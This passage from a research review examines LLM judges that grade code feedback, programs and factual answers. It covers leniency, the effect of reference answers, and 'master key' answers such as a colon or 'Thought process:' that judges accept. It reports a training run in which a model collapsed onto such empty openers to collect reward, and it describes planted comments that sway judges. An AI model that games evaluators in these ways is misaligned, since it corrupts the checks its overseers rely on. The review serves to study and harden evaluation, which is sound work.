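Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. A judge at exactly 96% and 25% would have a d′ of 1.1 and a c of −1.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its d′ is also 1.1 and its c is −0.4, so it was less lenient than the others but no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

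More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all fourteen judges. Some of these may be valid comments labelled invalid by mistake, since mislabelling just 2% of the valid comments would account for about a quarter of the "invalid" group. Rechecking the comments labelled invalid that every judge accepted would show how much of the leniency is real.

Majority voting helps only a little when the judges share the same weakness. A vote that accepted a comment if at least 8 of the 14 judges called it valid rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues instead propose a minority veto, which rejects a comment if 4 or more judges call it invalid, a threshold they chose using the human labels. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

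The researchers used these votes to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. The worst estimate by a single judge was 17.6 percentage points too low, putting Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2% when the true figure was 92.8%. Majority voting was off by up to 14.8 points, because a missing verdict counted against a comment. After the researchers repaired most of the badly formatted verdicts, the largest error was 4.8 points for majority voting and 2.8 points for the veto.

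The veto can give a good estimate of the share of valid comments while accepting more than two-thirds of the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 comments of which 925 are valid, it would reject about 42 valid comments and accept about 52 of the 75 invalid ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimate would be 93.5% instead of 92.5%.

The regression method estimates the judges' error rates and uses them to correct the scores. For each pair of writer and judge,

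share of comments accepted = g × a + (1 − g) × f

where g is the share of the writer's comments that are valid, a is the share of valid comments that the judge accepts, and f is its false-acceptance rate. Fourteen writers and fourteen judges give 196 such equations with 42 unknowns. An algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce the 196 observed shares.

The equations alone allow more than one answer. If a judge accepts 94.4% of a writer's comments, it might be perfect, with 94.4% of the comments valid, or it might accept 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, with 92.5% valid. Without any labels, the method was off by up to 15.8 points. Jain and colleagues therefore used human labels for some of the writers and penalised solutions that departed from them, most heavily for errors in the judges' rejection rates for invalid comments.

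Labels for one writer made the method as accurate as the best vote. Labels for five reduced its maximum error to 1.2 points, averaged over the six ways of choosing the five. Only six writers had labels, so each choice left just one for testing. Even the largest of the six errors was smaller than the best vote's. The method corrects only a writer's overall score and does not identify the invalid comments, so it would not stop a student from receiving bad advice.

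### Changes that do not affect what a program does

A judge's leniency can also depend on parts of a program that don't affect how it runs. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected human-written solutions to beginners' programming contests in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language they used 200 tasks, each with one correct and one wrong solution. They removed all comments and then made one of six changes. They prompted the judge to reason before giving its verdict.

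The table shows the average change in acceptance in percentage points, calculated from their results for six general-purpose judges in all five languages.

| Change to the program | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Comment reading "correct code" | +15.5 | +17.0 |
| Variables renamed with 24 random letters | +4.9 | +1.7 |
| One unused function added | +1.4 | −1.4 |
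| Comment saying an expert wrote it | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Comment saying a beginner wrote it | −4.4 | −6.7 |
| Comments misdescribing what the code does | −9.5 | −21.2 |

The "correct code" comment raised acceptance of wrong programs for every judge in every language, by 6.9 to 31.1 points. Acceptance of correct programs rose about as much, so the comment mainly made judges more lenient. CodeLlama 34B, a specialised programming model not included in the averages, accepted 97.9% of the wrong Python programs with this comment.

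Random variable names, by contrast, raised acceptance of wrong programs more than that of correct ones. The judges may have lost useful information, since a name like "total" indicates what a value should be and makes a mistake easier to notice. Moon and colleagues suggest instead that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. Consistent with this, longer random names made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient, while one-letter names made it stricter.

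The comment about an expert had little effect on average, but judges differed. GPT-4o accepted wrong programs 2.1 points more often, and Llama 3.1 70B accepted them 1.1 points less often. Comments that misdescribed the code caused the most rejections of correct programs. In one example, the judge cited the false description as its reason for rejecting a program it had previously accepted.

Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding several did. With six, Gemini's false-acceptance rate in Python rose from 36.5% to 55.1%. The programs also became more than four times as long, so the added length alone may explain the increase.

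Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases and trace the program through them. The misleading comments then had much less effect, but the "correct code" comment still raised false acceptances by 6.7 points, down from 11.7. On unaltered programs, the method made Gemini stricter and apparently worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, with d′ falling from 1.2 to 0.9. Gemini didn't actually run the tests, and it could make mistakes both in the expected answers and in tracing the code.

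### Why the errors go in different directions

The share of wrong items is probably not the main reason for the different results. About half the programs in Jin and Chen's study and in Moon and colleagues' study were wrong, compared with 7.6% of the labelled comments in Jain and colleagues' study. But nobody gave the judges the share, and they could hardly have inferred it from one student's program at a time. If they had been given the 7.6% figure, accepting most comments would have been reasonable, because with a d′ of 1.1, the criterion that maximises accuracy is about −2.3, which is even more lenient than the judges were.

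Models differ in leniency even when they grade the same programs with the same prompt. On Moon and colleagues' unaltered Python programs, GPT-4o accepted 36.9% of the wrong ones and 84.7% of the correct ones, while GPT-4o mini accepted 7.3% and 42.2%. Their d′ values are similar (1.4 and 1.3), but GPT-4o was lenient (c = −0.3) and GPT-4o mini was strict (c = 0.8). The choice of model cannot fully explain leniency, though, because GPT-4o was strict in Jin and Chen's study. None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, so newer judges may be more or less lenient.

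The prompt may explain part of GPT-4o's change. Jin and Chen asked for an immediate verdict from a "senior software engineer", while Moon and colleagues asked for reasoning first. Jain and colleagues also asked for reasoning first, but they told the judge that the comments and an accompanying corrected program came from a teaching assistant, when a model had written both. They did warn the judge that the comments might be invalid. Crediting an expert had little effect by itself in Moon and colleagues' experiment, so the corrected program may matter more. A judge that relies on the correction can accept any comment that matches it, even if the correction is wrong. Jain and colleagues did not test their judges without the corrected program.

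The kind of mistake probably matters too. Jin and Chen's HumanEval and MBPP bugs were alterations to correct programs, whereas Moon and colleagues used mistakes people had made while trying to solve the task. Crupi and colleagues tested both kinds on the same judge. They took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted, and used a program to insert a bug into each. GPT-4-turbo accepted at most 12% of these altered functions, compared with 50% of the Java functions and 35% of the Python functions that were wrong without being altered.

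Part of that gap comes from using functions that the judges had already correctly accepted. Another part comes from a tendency to reject correct code too, as GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones after the researchers had rewritten them without changing what they did. An inserted bug may also be easier to spot because it doesn't fit the code around it, as with corrupted mathematics answers. Invalid feedback may be even harder to catch, because the judge has to find the student's real mistake before it can tell that a plausible comment describes a different one.

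## Wrong factual answers

A judge can check a sum by redoing it and a short program by tracing it, but it cannot work out the year a bridge opened. Without a reference answer, it has to rely on what it learned in training. Suppose the bridge opened in 1931 and the answer is 1932. If the judge learned the correct year, it can reject the answer, and if it learned no year, it can only go by how plausible 1932 sounds. If it wrongly learned 1932, it will accept the wrong answer and would reject the right one.

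Thakur and colleagues' guessing model assumes that a judge grades correctly when it can answer the question itself and guesses otherwise. If a judge can answer 80% of the questions and accepts 60% of responses to the rest, it would accept 12% of wrong answers if they were spread evenly across questions. But wrong answers come mostly from hard questions. If the judge can answer only 40% of those, its false-acceptance rate is 36%, and the rate is higher still if it has learned some answers incorrectly.

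### Questions the judge could not answer itself

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this link between answering and grading in *No Free Labels*. They had financial professionals write BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers. Each question took about an hour to write and check. In one, Abigail leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to work out how the lease affects her 2023 accounts. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, at $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A judge that hasn't learned this rule could easily accept $3,000, the amount she paid in 2023.

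The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. The professionals who had written the finance questions also graded the responses to them. They had the reference answer and marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The graders reached no clear verdict on 14% of the responses, which left 1,036.

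Five of the six models then judged these responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. The table shows their agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Questions it had answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human reference | Questions it had missed: no reference | Own answer | Human reference |
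|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. A human reference raised GPT-4o's κ by 0.65 on the questions it had answered incorrectly and by 0.13 on those it had answered correctly.

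Comparing the two halves of a row is less reliable, because κ depends partly on how many of the responses are correct, and the two halves cover different questions. This may explain why GPT-4o with a human reference seems to do better on the questions it had missed. But the 0.81 and the 0.16 come from the same responses, so the missing reference must have caused the drop. GPT-4o missed about 60 questions, and the margin of error on both figures is roughly 0.14. Each model answered each question only once, so it may have known some of the answers it got wrong.

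The judge's own answer can't replace a known-correct answer, because it is wrong on the questions the judge missed. In a second test, the judges had to pick the correct response from a pair. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its κ rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had missed. Telling a judge to solve the problem first therefore helps mostly on problems it can solve.

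A weak judge with good references can outperform a strong judge without them. With human references, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.54 and 0.56 in the two halves of the table, while GPT-4o using its own answers scored 0.52 and 0.13. These figures are not strictly comparable because the two models missed different questions, but Krumdick and colleagues report that Qwen could also outperform GPT-4o on the same responses. Qwen's advantage is almost entirely on the hard questions.

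The reference has to be correct, but it can come from a model. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a κ of 0.69 (±0.06) with human references, 0.61 (±0.07) with GPT-4o's answers and 0.46 with no reference. The first two ranges overlap, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Checking a model's answer may therefore be enough, and it usually takes less work than writing one.

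Human references reduced both false acceptances and false rejections. They also narrowed the gap between how often judges accepted their own wrong answers and how often they accepted other models'. Krumdick and colleagues treat this gap as self-preference, but they didn't apply the control that Roytburg and colleagues later introduced, so shared mistakes could explain much of it. The earlier *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) similarly found that models that had answered a question wrongly could still judge answers to it accurately when given the reference.

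All five judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models can probably answer more of the questions in BFF-Bench, which would make them better at judging it without a reference. They should still have trouble judging answers to questions they can't answer themselves, and those are the questions people most need a benchmark for.

### Leniency without a reference

Low agreement doesn't show whether a judge accepts or rejects too much. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that the errors leaned towards acceptance. Across three languages, the judges tended to credit wrong answers when they had no reference answer. The study first tests the judge's knowledge of the task it will grade, then tests how its verdicts change with the presence and position of the reference answer in the prompt.

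Adding the reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. The changes generally agreed with human grades on a subset of the answers. The 85% is a maximum, and it counts changed verdicts rather than false acceptances.

It also reflects the effect of including the reference, not the effect of its position. An experimenter can isolate the effect of position by moving the same reference from before the answer to after it. Any verdict that changes is unreliable, because the evidence is the same. Thakur and colleagues had already seen some verdicts change when they changed only the order of the accepted answers.

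Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with reference answers before relying on a judge that doesn't have them. If the references are sound and most of the verdicts they change go from "correct" to "incorrect", the judge was accepting wrong answers that it couldn't check.

One plausible reason for the leniency is that a judge accepts an answer when it looks for an error and can't identify one. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single responses to 5,000 prompts without a reference. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most responses seeming strong when seen alone. The responses came from a preference dataset, so a high rating was not necessarily a mistake. But with these ratings, a cut-off in the middle of the scale would accept almost every response.

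Removing the reference does not make every judge lenient. In the solar-cell study by Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted more wrong answers without the reference, but it also rejected far more correct ones, and its criterion stayed on the strict side. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge is less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the model and the prompt determine whether it accepts or rejects doubtful answers.

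### When the reference contradicts the judge's belief

Giving the judge a reference creates a new problem when the reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee et al., 2026) created such conflicts by replacing the correct reference with a wrong name or thing, and found that the judge's scores became unreliable. For example, if the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference is "Sydney", a judge that grades strictly against the reference should accept "Sydney" and reject "Canberra", while a judge that relies on its own knowledge will do the opposite.

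This experiment measures whether a judge follows the reference, not whether its verdicts are true. If the reference gives another city as Australia's capital, accepting "Canberra" counts as an error even though the answer is correct. In practice, the result depends on whether the judge or the reference is wrong.

| | Judge follows the reference | Judge follows its own belief |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right, belief wrong | Grades correctly | Accepts wrong answers that match its belief and rejects correct ones |
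| Reference wrong, belief right | Rejects correct answers and accepts those with the same mistake as the reference | Grades correctly |

Krumdick and colleagues also tested judges with wrong references, which people made by editing the correct ones to change the final answer while keeping much the same style. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' κ fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when they had no reference. The judges accepted few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones, so they were mostly following the reference. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not lower κ (0.50), presumably because it gave the judges nothing to compare the answer with.

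Some judges still accepted correct answers that contradicted the altered reference. In most of these cases the judge had misread, for instance by claiming that the answer and the reference agreed. In others it noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it. Only the judge's explanation gives any sign of whether a correct verdict came from knowledge or carelessness.

Whether overruling is a good idea depends on how reliable each side is. Let r be the probability that the reference is right and k the probability that the judge's own answer is right. If their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, then

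probability that the reference is right = r(1 − k) / [r(1 − k) + k(1 − r)]

If the reference is right 95% of the time and the judge is right 70% of the time, the reference is right in 89% of such conflicts. If the judge is right 98% of the time, the reference is right in only 28% of them. A very capable judge that always followed the reference would therefore repeat many of the reference's mistakes. These figures are invented, and a judge that is right 98% of the time overall may do much worse on the hard questions where conflicts arise.

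Reference answers are wrong often enough to matter. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references for their 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. A judge could grade against the reference and separately flag any reference that conflicts with its own answer. A person could then check the flagged references, instead of the judge overriding them without a record.

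### Correct answers missing from the reference

Even a correct reference can be incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how much this matters for short factual questions. On 624 answers, a judge that saw the list of accepted answers and gave a yes-or-no verdict made 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones. Most of the strict errors occurred where the list was incomplete. (Both counts are out of all 624 answers, so they aren't error rates, but they show a strong lean towards rejection.)

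One question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but the reference gave only the end. Another reference was out of date, so the judge rejected an answer that was now correct. Feng and colleagues audited the references for 52 questions and found 11 reference lists that were partly wrong and 3 that they couldn't settle.

A more lenient instruction wouldn't fix this, because the judge lacks information. The researchers looked at 26 answers that the dataset labeled wrong but their annotators had found to be correct. LLM judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

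Feng and colleagues designed a grader called FactForm around this finding. An LLM first writes search queries from the question alone, a program collects passages from Wikipedia, and the LLM condenses them into a short note. The answer plays no part in the search, so it can't steer the evidence in its own favour. The judge then fills in a form with these steps:

1. Does the response commit to a single answer?
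2. Does that answer match a reference?
3. If not, does the note support or contradict it?
4. If the answer differs from every reference and the note is silent or missing, is the answer correct as far as the judge knows?
5. Does the response contain a false statement about the thing the question asks?

A program converts these choices into a score. A match earns 1 without any use of the note, and a false statement at the last step cuts the score to a quarter. A small part of the final score comes from the judge's estimate of whether the answer is correct.

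The main test used answers that five older systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set based on people's web searches. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the reference answers, and a third settled their disagreements. For graders that only accept or reject, the columns below are the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. For graders that also give partial credit, they are average scores.

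| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit denied to correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Reference appears somewhere in the answer | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| LLM judge with references, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| LLM judge with references, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

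The yes-or-no judge separates correct from wrong answers well (d′ of about 2.8) but is strict (c of about 0.5). It accepts very few wrong answers and rejects one correct answer in five. FactForm cuts the credit denied to correct answers by more than half but gives more credit to wrong ones. It makes some of these lenient errors because a loosely worded note appears to support a wrong answer.

FactForm's advantage also depends on the judge and the references. All the LLM results in the table come from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm's balanced error (the average of the two columns) was no lower than that of the judges that saw only references. Even with DeepSeek, the yes-or-no judge was more accurate than FactForm on answers that the dataset had marked correct, so FactForm's gain came entirely from answers marked wrong.

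The researchers estimated that about 30% of those answers were actually correct. As with the mislabelled mathematics answers, this inflates the measured false-acceptance rate. A well-informed judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones would appear to accept 32% of the wrong ones. A judge that relies only on the reference would seem much less lenient, because it would also reject correct answers missing from the reference. A fair comparison of judges with and without references requires labels from people who have checked the facts.

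Allowing a judge to answer "cannot judge" doesn't solve the problem either. In four earlier graders that Feng and colleagues examined, 79% to 89% of the answers given this verdict were correct. Treating the verdict as a rejection would therefore penalise mostly correct answers, and excluding them would make the answering model look worse than it is.

### When a reference reduces false acceptance

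*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares giving a judge the reference answer with giving it background knowledge about the question. On 500 pairs, a judge with neither had a balanced accuracy of 64.5%. Background knowledge raised this to 85.2%, the reference answer alone to 91.9%, and both together to about 90%.

The judge was looking for errors, so the paper's false-positive rate of 4.4% for the reference condition is the share of correct answers that the judge flagged as wrong. Together with the balanced accuracy, this rate implies that the judge missed about 12% of the wrong answers. The paper cautions that the rate is low partly because the correct answers repeated the reference. Even a rule that looked for identical text would have accepted them. Correct answers worded differently from the reference would be a harder test, as the 82.1% for exact match in Feng and colleagues' study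 suggests.

The same paper also tested references for summaries, where many different texts can be equally good. A judge with a reference summary flagged more of the error-free sentences than one without. The evidence is weak, since the increase was statistically significant under strict scoring of the judge's output (p = 0.047) but not under generous scoring (p = 0.133). A plausible explanation is that a good summary may include a true detail that the reference leaves out, and the judge may flag that detail as an error.

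*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers about statutes with the verdicts of two human raters, who had the official answers and the relevant legal documents. The published counts imply that the judge accepted 3.2% of the wrong answers and rejected 15.0% of the correct ones. It sometimes rejected an answer as not specific enough when the answer was consistent with the facts and a human rater would have accepted it.

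A reference therefore reduces false acceptance most when the judge doesn't know the answer and the reference is right. It adds few false rejections if it also covers every acceptable answer or explains enough for the judge to recognise one. Krumdick and colleagues' long expert answers did this well enough that both false acceptances and false rejections fell. A short list of accepted names often omits correct answers, which the judge then rejects.

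When a judge has such a list, its acceptances deserve more trust than its rejections. In Feng and colleagues' sample, only about 4% of the answers that the dataset had marked correct were wrong, while 30% of those marked wrong were correct. A second check is therefore much more useful for rejected answers than for accepted ones. It should use outside evidence, because a judge that relies on its own memory is again grading questions it may be unable to answer.

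## Blank, punctuation-only and opening-phrase answers that judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges accept answers with no content, even though the judges have the reference answer and only need to compare the two. A colon, a blank space or the words "Thought process:" can be enough for a judge to mark an answer correct. They call such answers master keys because the same one works on thousands of unrelated questions.

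### The training run that revealed the problem

Zhao and colleagues found master keys by accident while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a check of each answer. The model trained on 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the reference and replied "yes" or "no", and only a "yes" earned a reward.

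During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) as its behaviour moved sharply away from where it had started. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. Its whole answer was "Thought Process:" for 94.26% of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." for another 3.00%. Most of the rest were variants such as "To solve this problem, I'll follow these steps:", with no steps following.

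Phrases like these are called reasoning openers because they introduce reasoning but contain none. The judge accepted about 90% of these answers, so anyone watching only the reward would have concluded that the model had become very good at answering questions. Training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, so a judge error that the model can trigger at will does far more damage than a random one.

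Not every training run collapses this way, and Zhao and colleagues compare theirs with one that did not. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty answers.

### Ten answers with no content

Zhao and colleagues chose ten fixed answers to find out how common the fault was. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three were the English openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution". The other three were translations of "Solution" into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

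They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five datasets. Three contained math problems: GSM8K (1,319 school word problems), MATH (5,000 harder problems) and AIME (933 competition problems from 1983 to 2024). The other two were Multi-subject RLVR, with 6,000 factual and common-sense questions, and a sample of 5,000 open-ended questions from NaturalReasoning. Each judge therefore graded more than 180,000 empty answers.

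The general-purpose judges received the question, the answer and the reference. The prompt told them to compare only the final answer with the reference and to reply "YES" or "NO" without explanation. It also told them to reply "NO" if the solution was unclear or incomplete, so accepting a colon was contrary to the instructions.

Every time a judge accepts a blank, punctuation-only or opening-phrase answer, it makes an error, so these answers avoid most of the doubts that surround other measurements of false acceptance. A colon is wrong even if the reference answer is mistaken or omits a valid alternative. It has no clarity, politeness or useful detail that a judge might reasonably value more than a human rater does. The judge also doesn't have to solve the problem to reject a colon, so the difficulty of the question doesn't explain the error.

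Results for the blank space need some caution, because an empty answer may expose a fault in the software that assembles the prompt. Usami and colleagues recommend testing judges on empty and whitespace-only inputs separately from ordinary text. The averages below include the blank space as one of the ten answers.

### How often judges accepted them

All the judges in the next table date from 2024 or 2025. The first column of figures shows the average rate over the ten answers and five datasets. The second shows the highest rate for any one answer on any one dataset. The last column shows how well the judge agreed with human graders on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's κ.

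| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance | κ with human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge (trained verifier) | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| General-Verifier (trained verifier) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
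| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |

Averages hide large differences between datasets. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on Multi-subject RLVR and 28.2% on AIME, while GPT-4o accepted 10.4% on Multi-subject RLVR and 3.6% on AIME. A researcher who tested only factual questions would therefore rank the two judges in the opposite order from one who tested only competition mathematics.

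The exact wording also matters. The next table gives the acceptance rate for each answer, averaged over the five datasets.

| Answer | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 87% | 57% | 21% | 27% |
| Full stop | 84% | 66% | 6% | 9% |
| Comma | 86% | 62% | 1% | 4% |
| Colon | 87% | 69% | 10% | 25% |
| "Thought process:" | 83% | 79% | 19% | 13% |
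| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 69% | 78% | 35% | 23% |
| "Solution" | 82% | 82% | 30% | 16% |
| "Solution" in Chinese | 84% | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| "Solution" in Japanese | 67% | 41% | 1% | 3% |
| "Solution" in Spanish | 77% | 54% | 4% | 1% |

Zhao and colleagues consider opening phrases more dangerous than symbols. That holds for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, but Claude accepted the blank space and the colon most often, and Llama accepted almost any of these answers. General-Verifier's acceptance rate varied the most from one answer to another. On AIME, it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. A judge that rejects one empty answer may therefore still accept another, and automated searches have found many more that judges accept.

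### High agreement with people and the same fault

Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run, looked like a good choice by the usual measure, agreement with human graders. Zhao and colleagues had it grade 500 ordinary answers, 100 from each dataset, all written by a version of Qwen2.5-7B. Five of the researchers, who could use a search engine but not an LLM, graded the same answers independently, and their majority verdict served as the correct grade. Qwen2.5-72B's κ with these verdicts was 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90.

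The formula for κ shows what 0.88 means in practice:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose half of the 500 answers were correct. A judge that guessed would agree with the graders on about 50% of them, so a κ of 0.88 would mean agreement on 94%, or 470 answers. Even if all 30 errors were false acceptances, the judge would have accepted only 12% of the 250 wrong answers, compared with the 66.8% of empty answers it accepted.

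The two results are compatible because κ describes only the kinds of answers in the sample. Models normally try to answer the question, so a sample of their work contains almost no empty answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that only 19 of a small Qwen model's 174,760 answers to mathematics problems fell into any of 14 categories of trick answer, such as lone symbols, gibberish and openers. At that rate, a sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of containing even one. If someone added five by hand and the judge accepted three or four of them, agreement in the example would fall only from 94% to about 93%. Training then changes the mix of answers, as it did when openers came to make up nearly all of them.

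Lyu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on 1,000 ordinary answers, half of them wrong. Its balanced accuracy was 98.7%, so it accepted at most 2.6% of the wrong answers. But with the same prompt, it accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 86% of 471 mathematics problems.

A judge that agrees more with people can still accept more empty answers. In Zhao and colleagues' results, Llama 3 70B had a slightly higher κ than Qwen2.5-7B (0.81 versus 0.80) but accepted more than six times as many empty answers.

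A low decision threshold can't easily explain these results. An ordinary wrong answer usually has some evidence in its favour, such as relevant working or a number of about the right size, while a colon has none. A threshold low enough to accept the colon should also accept nearly every wrong answer, but Qwen2.5-7B rejected almost all the ordinary ones. The model is probably not grading empty answers at all. A rate measured with master keys is therefore a poor estimate of a judge's general leniency, and a stricter threshold may not fix the problem.

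### Larger judges and judges that reason

Larger models did not reliably accept fewer empty answers. Zhao and colleagues tested seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty answers, but its κ with human graders was only 0.10, so it was useless as a judge. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The middle sizes accepted fairly few empty answers and agreed well with the human graders. This pattern may be peculiar to Qwen2.5, since the two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both accepted more than three-quarters of the empty answers.

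Asking the judge to reason first had mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues told four judges to think step by step, collected five verdicts on each answer and took the majority. Each cell below shows the average percentage of empty answers accepted, first with the original prompt and then with reasoning and voting.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
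| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 / 5.3 | 9.0 / 34.6 | 66.2 / 43.4 | 55.0 / 30.8 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 / 34.5 | 15.2 / 23.9 | 76.6 / 66.8 | 83.0 / 48.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 / 95.5 | 12.8 / 87.6 | 83.4 / 96.7 | 79.1 / 77.9 |
| MATH | 78.7 / 81.0 | 22.1 / 51.6 | 87.7 / 82.8 | 85.6 / 42.5 |
| AIME | 54.0 / 38.1 | 3.9 / 4.2 | 89.1 / 57.4 | 82.0 / 7.9 |

Reasoning and voting helped both Llama models on most datasets and made Qwen2.5-7B worse on all five. Qwen2.5-72B improved greatly on the factual questions but accepted even more empty answers on GSM8K. We can't tell whether reasoning or voting mattered more, because the experiment changed both at once. Voting probably mattered less, because the researchers used a setting with little randomness, so five verdicts on the same answer would usually agree.

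### Removing the question from the prompt

Removing the question, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference, was a much simpler change and worked better in mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME. It fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on Multi-subject RLVR, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. Qwen2.5-7B improved on every dataset, although it still accepted "Solution" on 22.2% of MATH problems.

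Removing the question can make judging less accurate outside mathematics, because the judge sometimes needs it to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. If the reference is "3 hours" and the answer is "180", the judge can tell only from the question whether 180 means minutes. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend removing the question for mathematics but advise caution elsewhere. They give no figures for how the shorter prompt affects ordinary answers. If it makes the judge reject more correct answers, that might outweigh the benefit.

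Removing the question from the prompt does not reliably prevent these errors, even in mathematics. When Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems in Lyu and colleagues' test, the prompt also left out the question, and it told the judge to reject nonsensical answers. With Zhao and colleagues' shorter prompt, the same model accepted that phrase on 12.1% of MATH problems and on none from GSM8K or AIME. The problems differed somewhat, but the wording of the prompt more likely explains such a large gap.

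### Why a judge might accept an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues offer a different hypothesis for each range of model sizes. The smallest model may compare the text literally, and so reject anything that looks different from the reference. Models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters may detect loose similarities in meaning without being able to check details. The middle sizes may be able to make the comparison properly. The largest may solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution, instead of the submitted answer, with the reference. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did this in its written replies. Since the reference is normally right, a judge that does this and solves the problem correctly will find a match and reply "yes", whatever answer it was supposed to grade.

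The last hypothesis has the most evidence. When the question was removed, the judge had nothing to solve, and Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptances in mathematics nearly vanished. The results with reasoning also fit. For all four judges, acceptance was highest on GSM8K, the easiest of the three mathematics datasets, lower on MATH and lowest on AIME. Llama 3 8B's rates, for example, were 77.9%, 42.5% and 7.9%. A small model can solve most school word problems but few competition problems, so its own solution would match the reference less often on the harder datasets.

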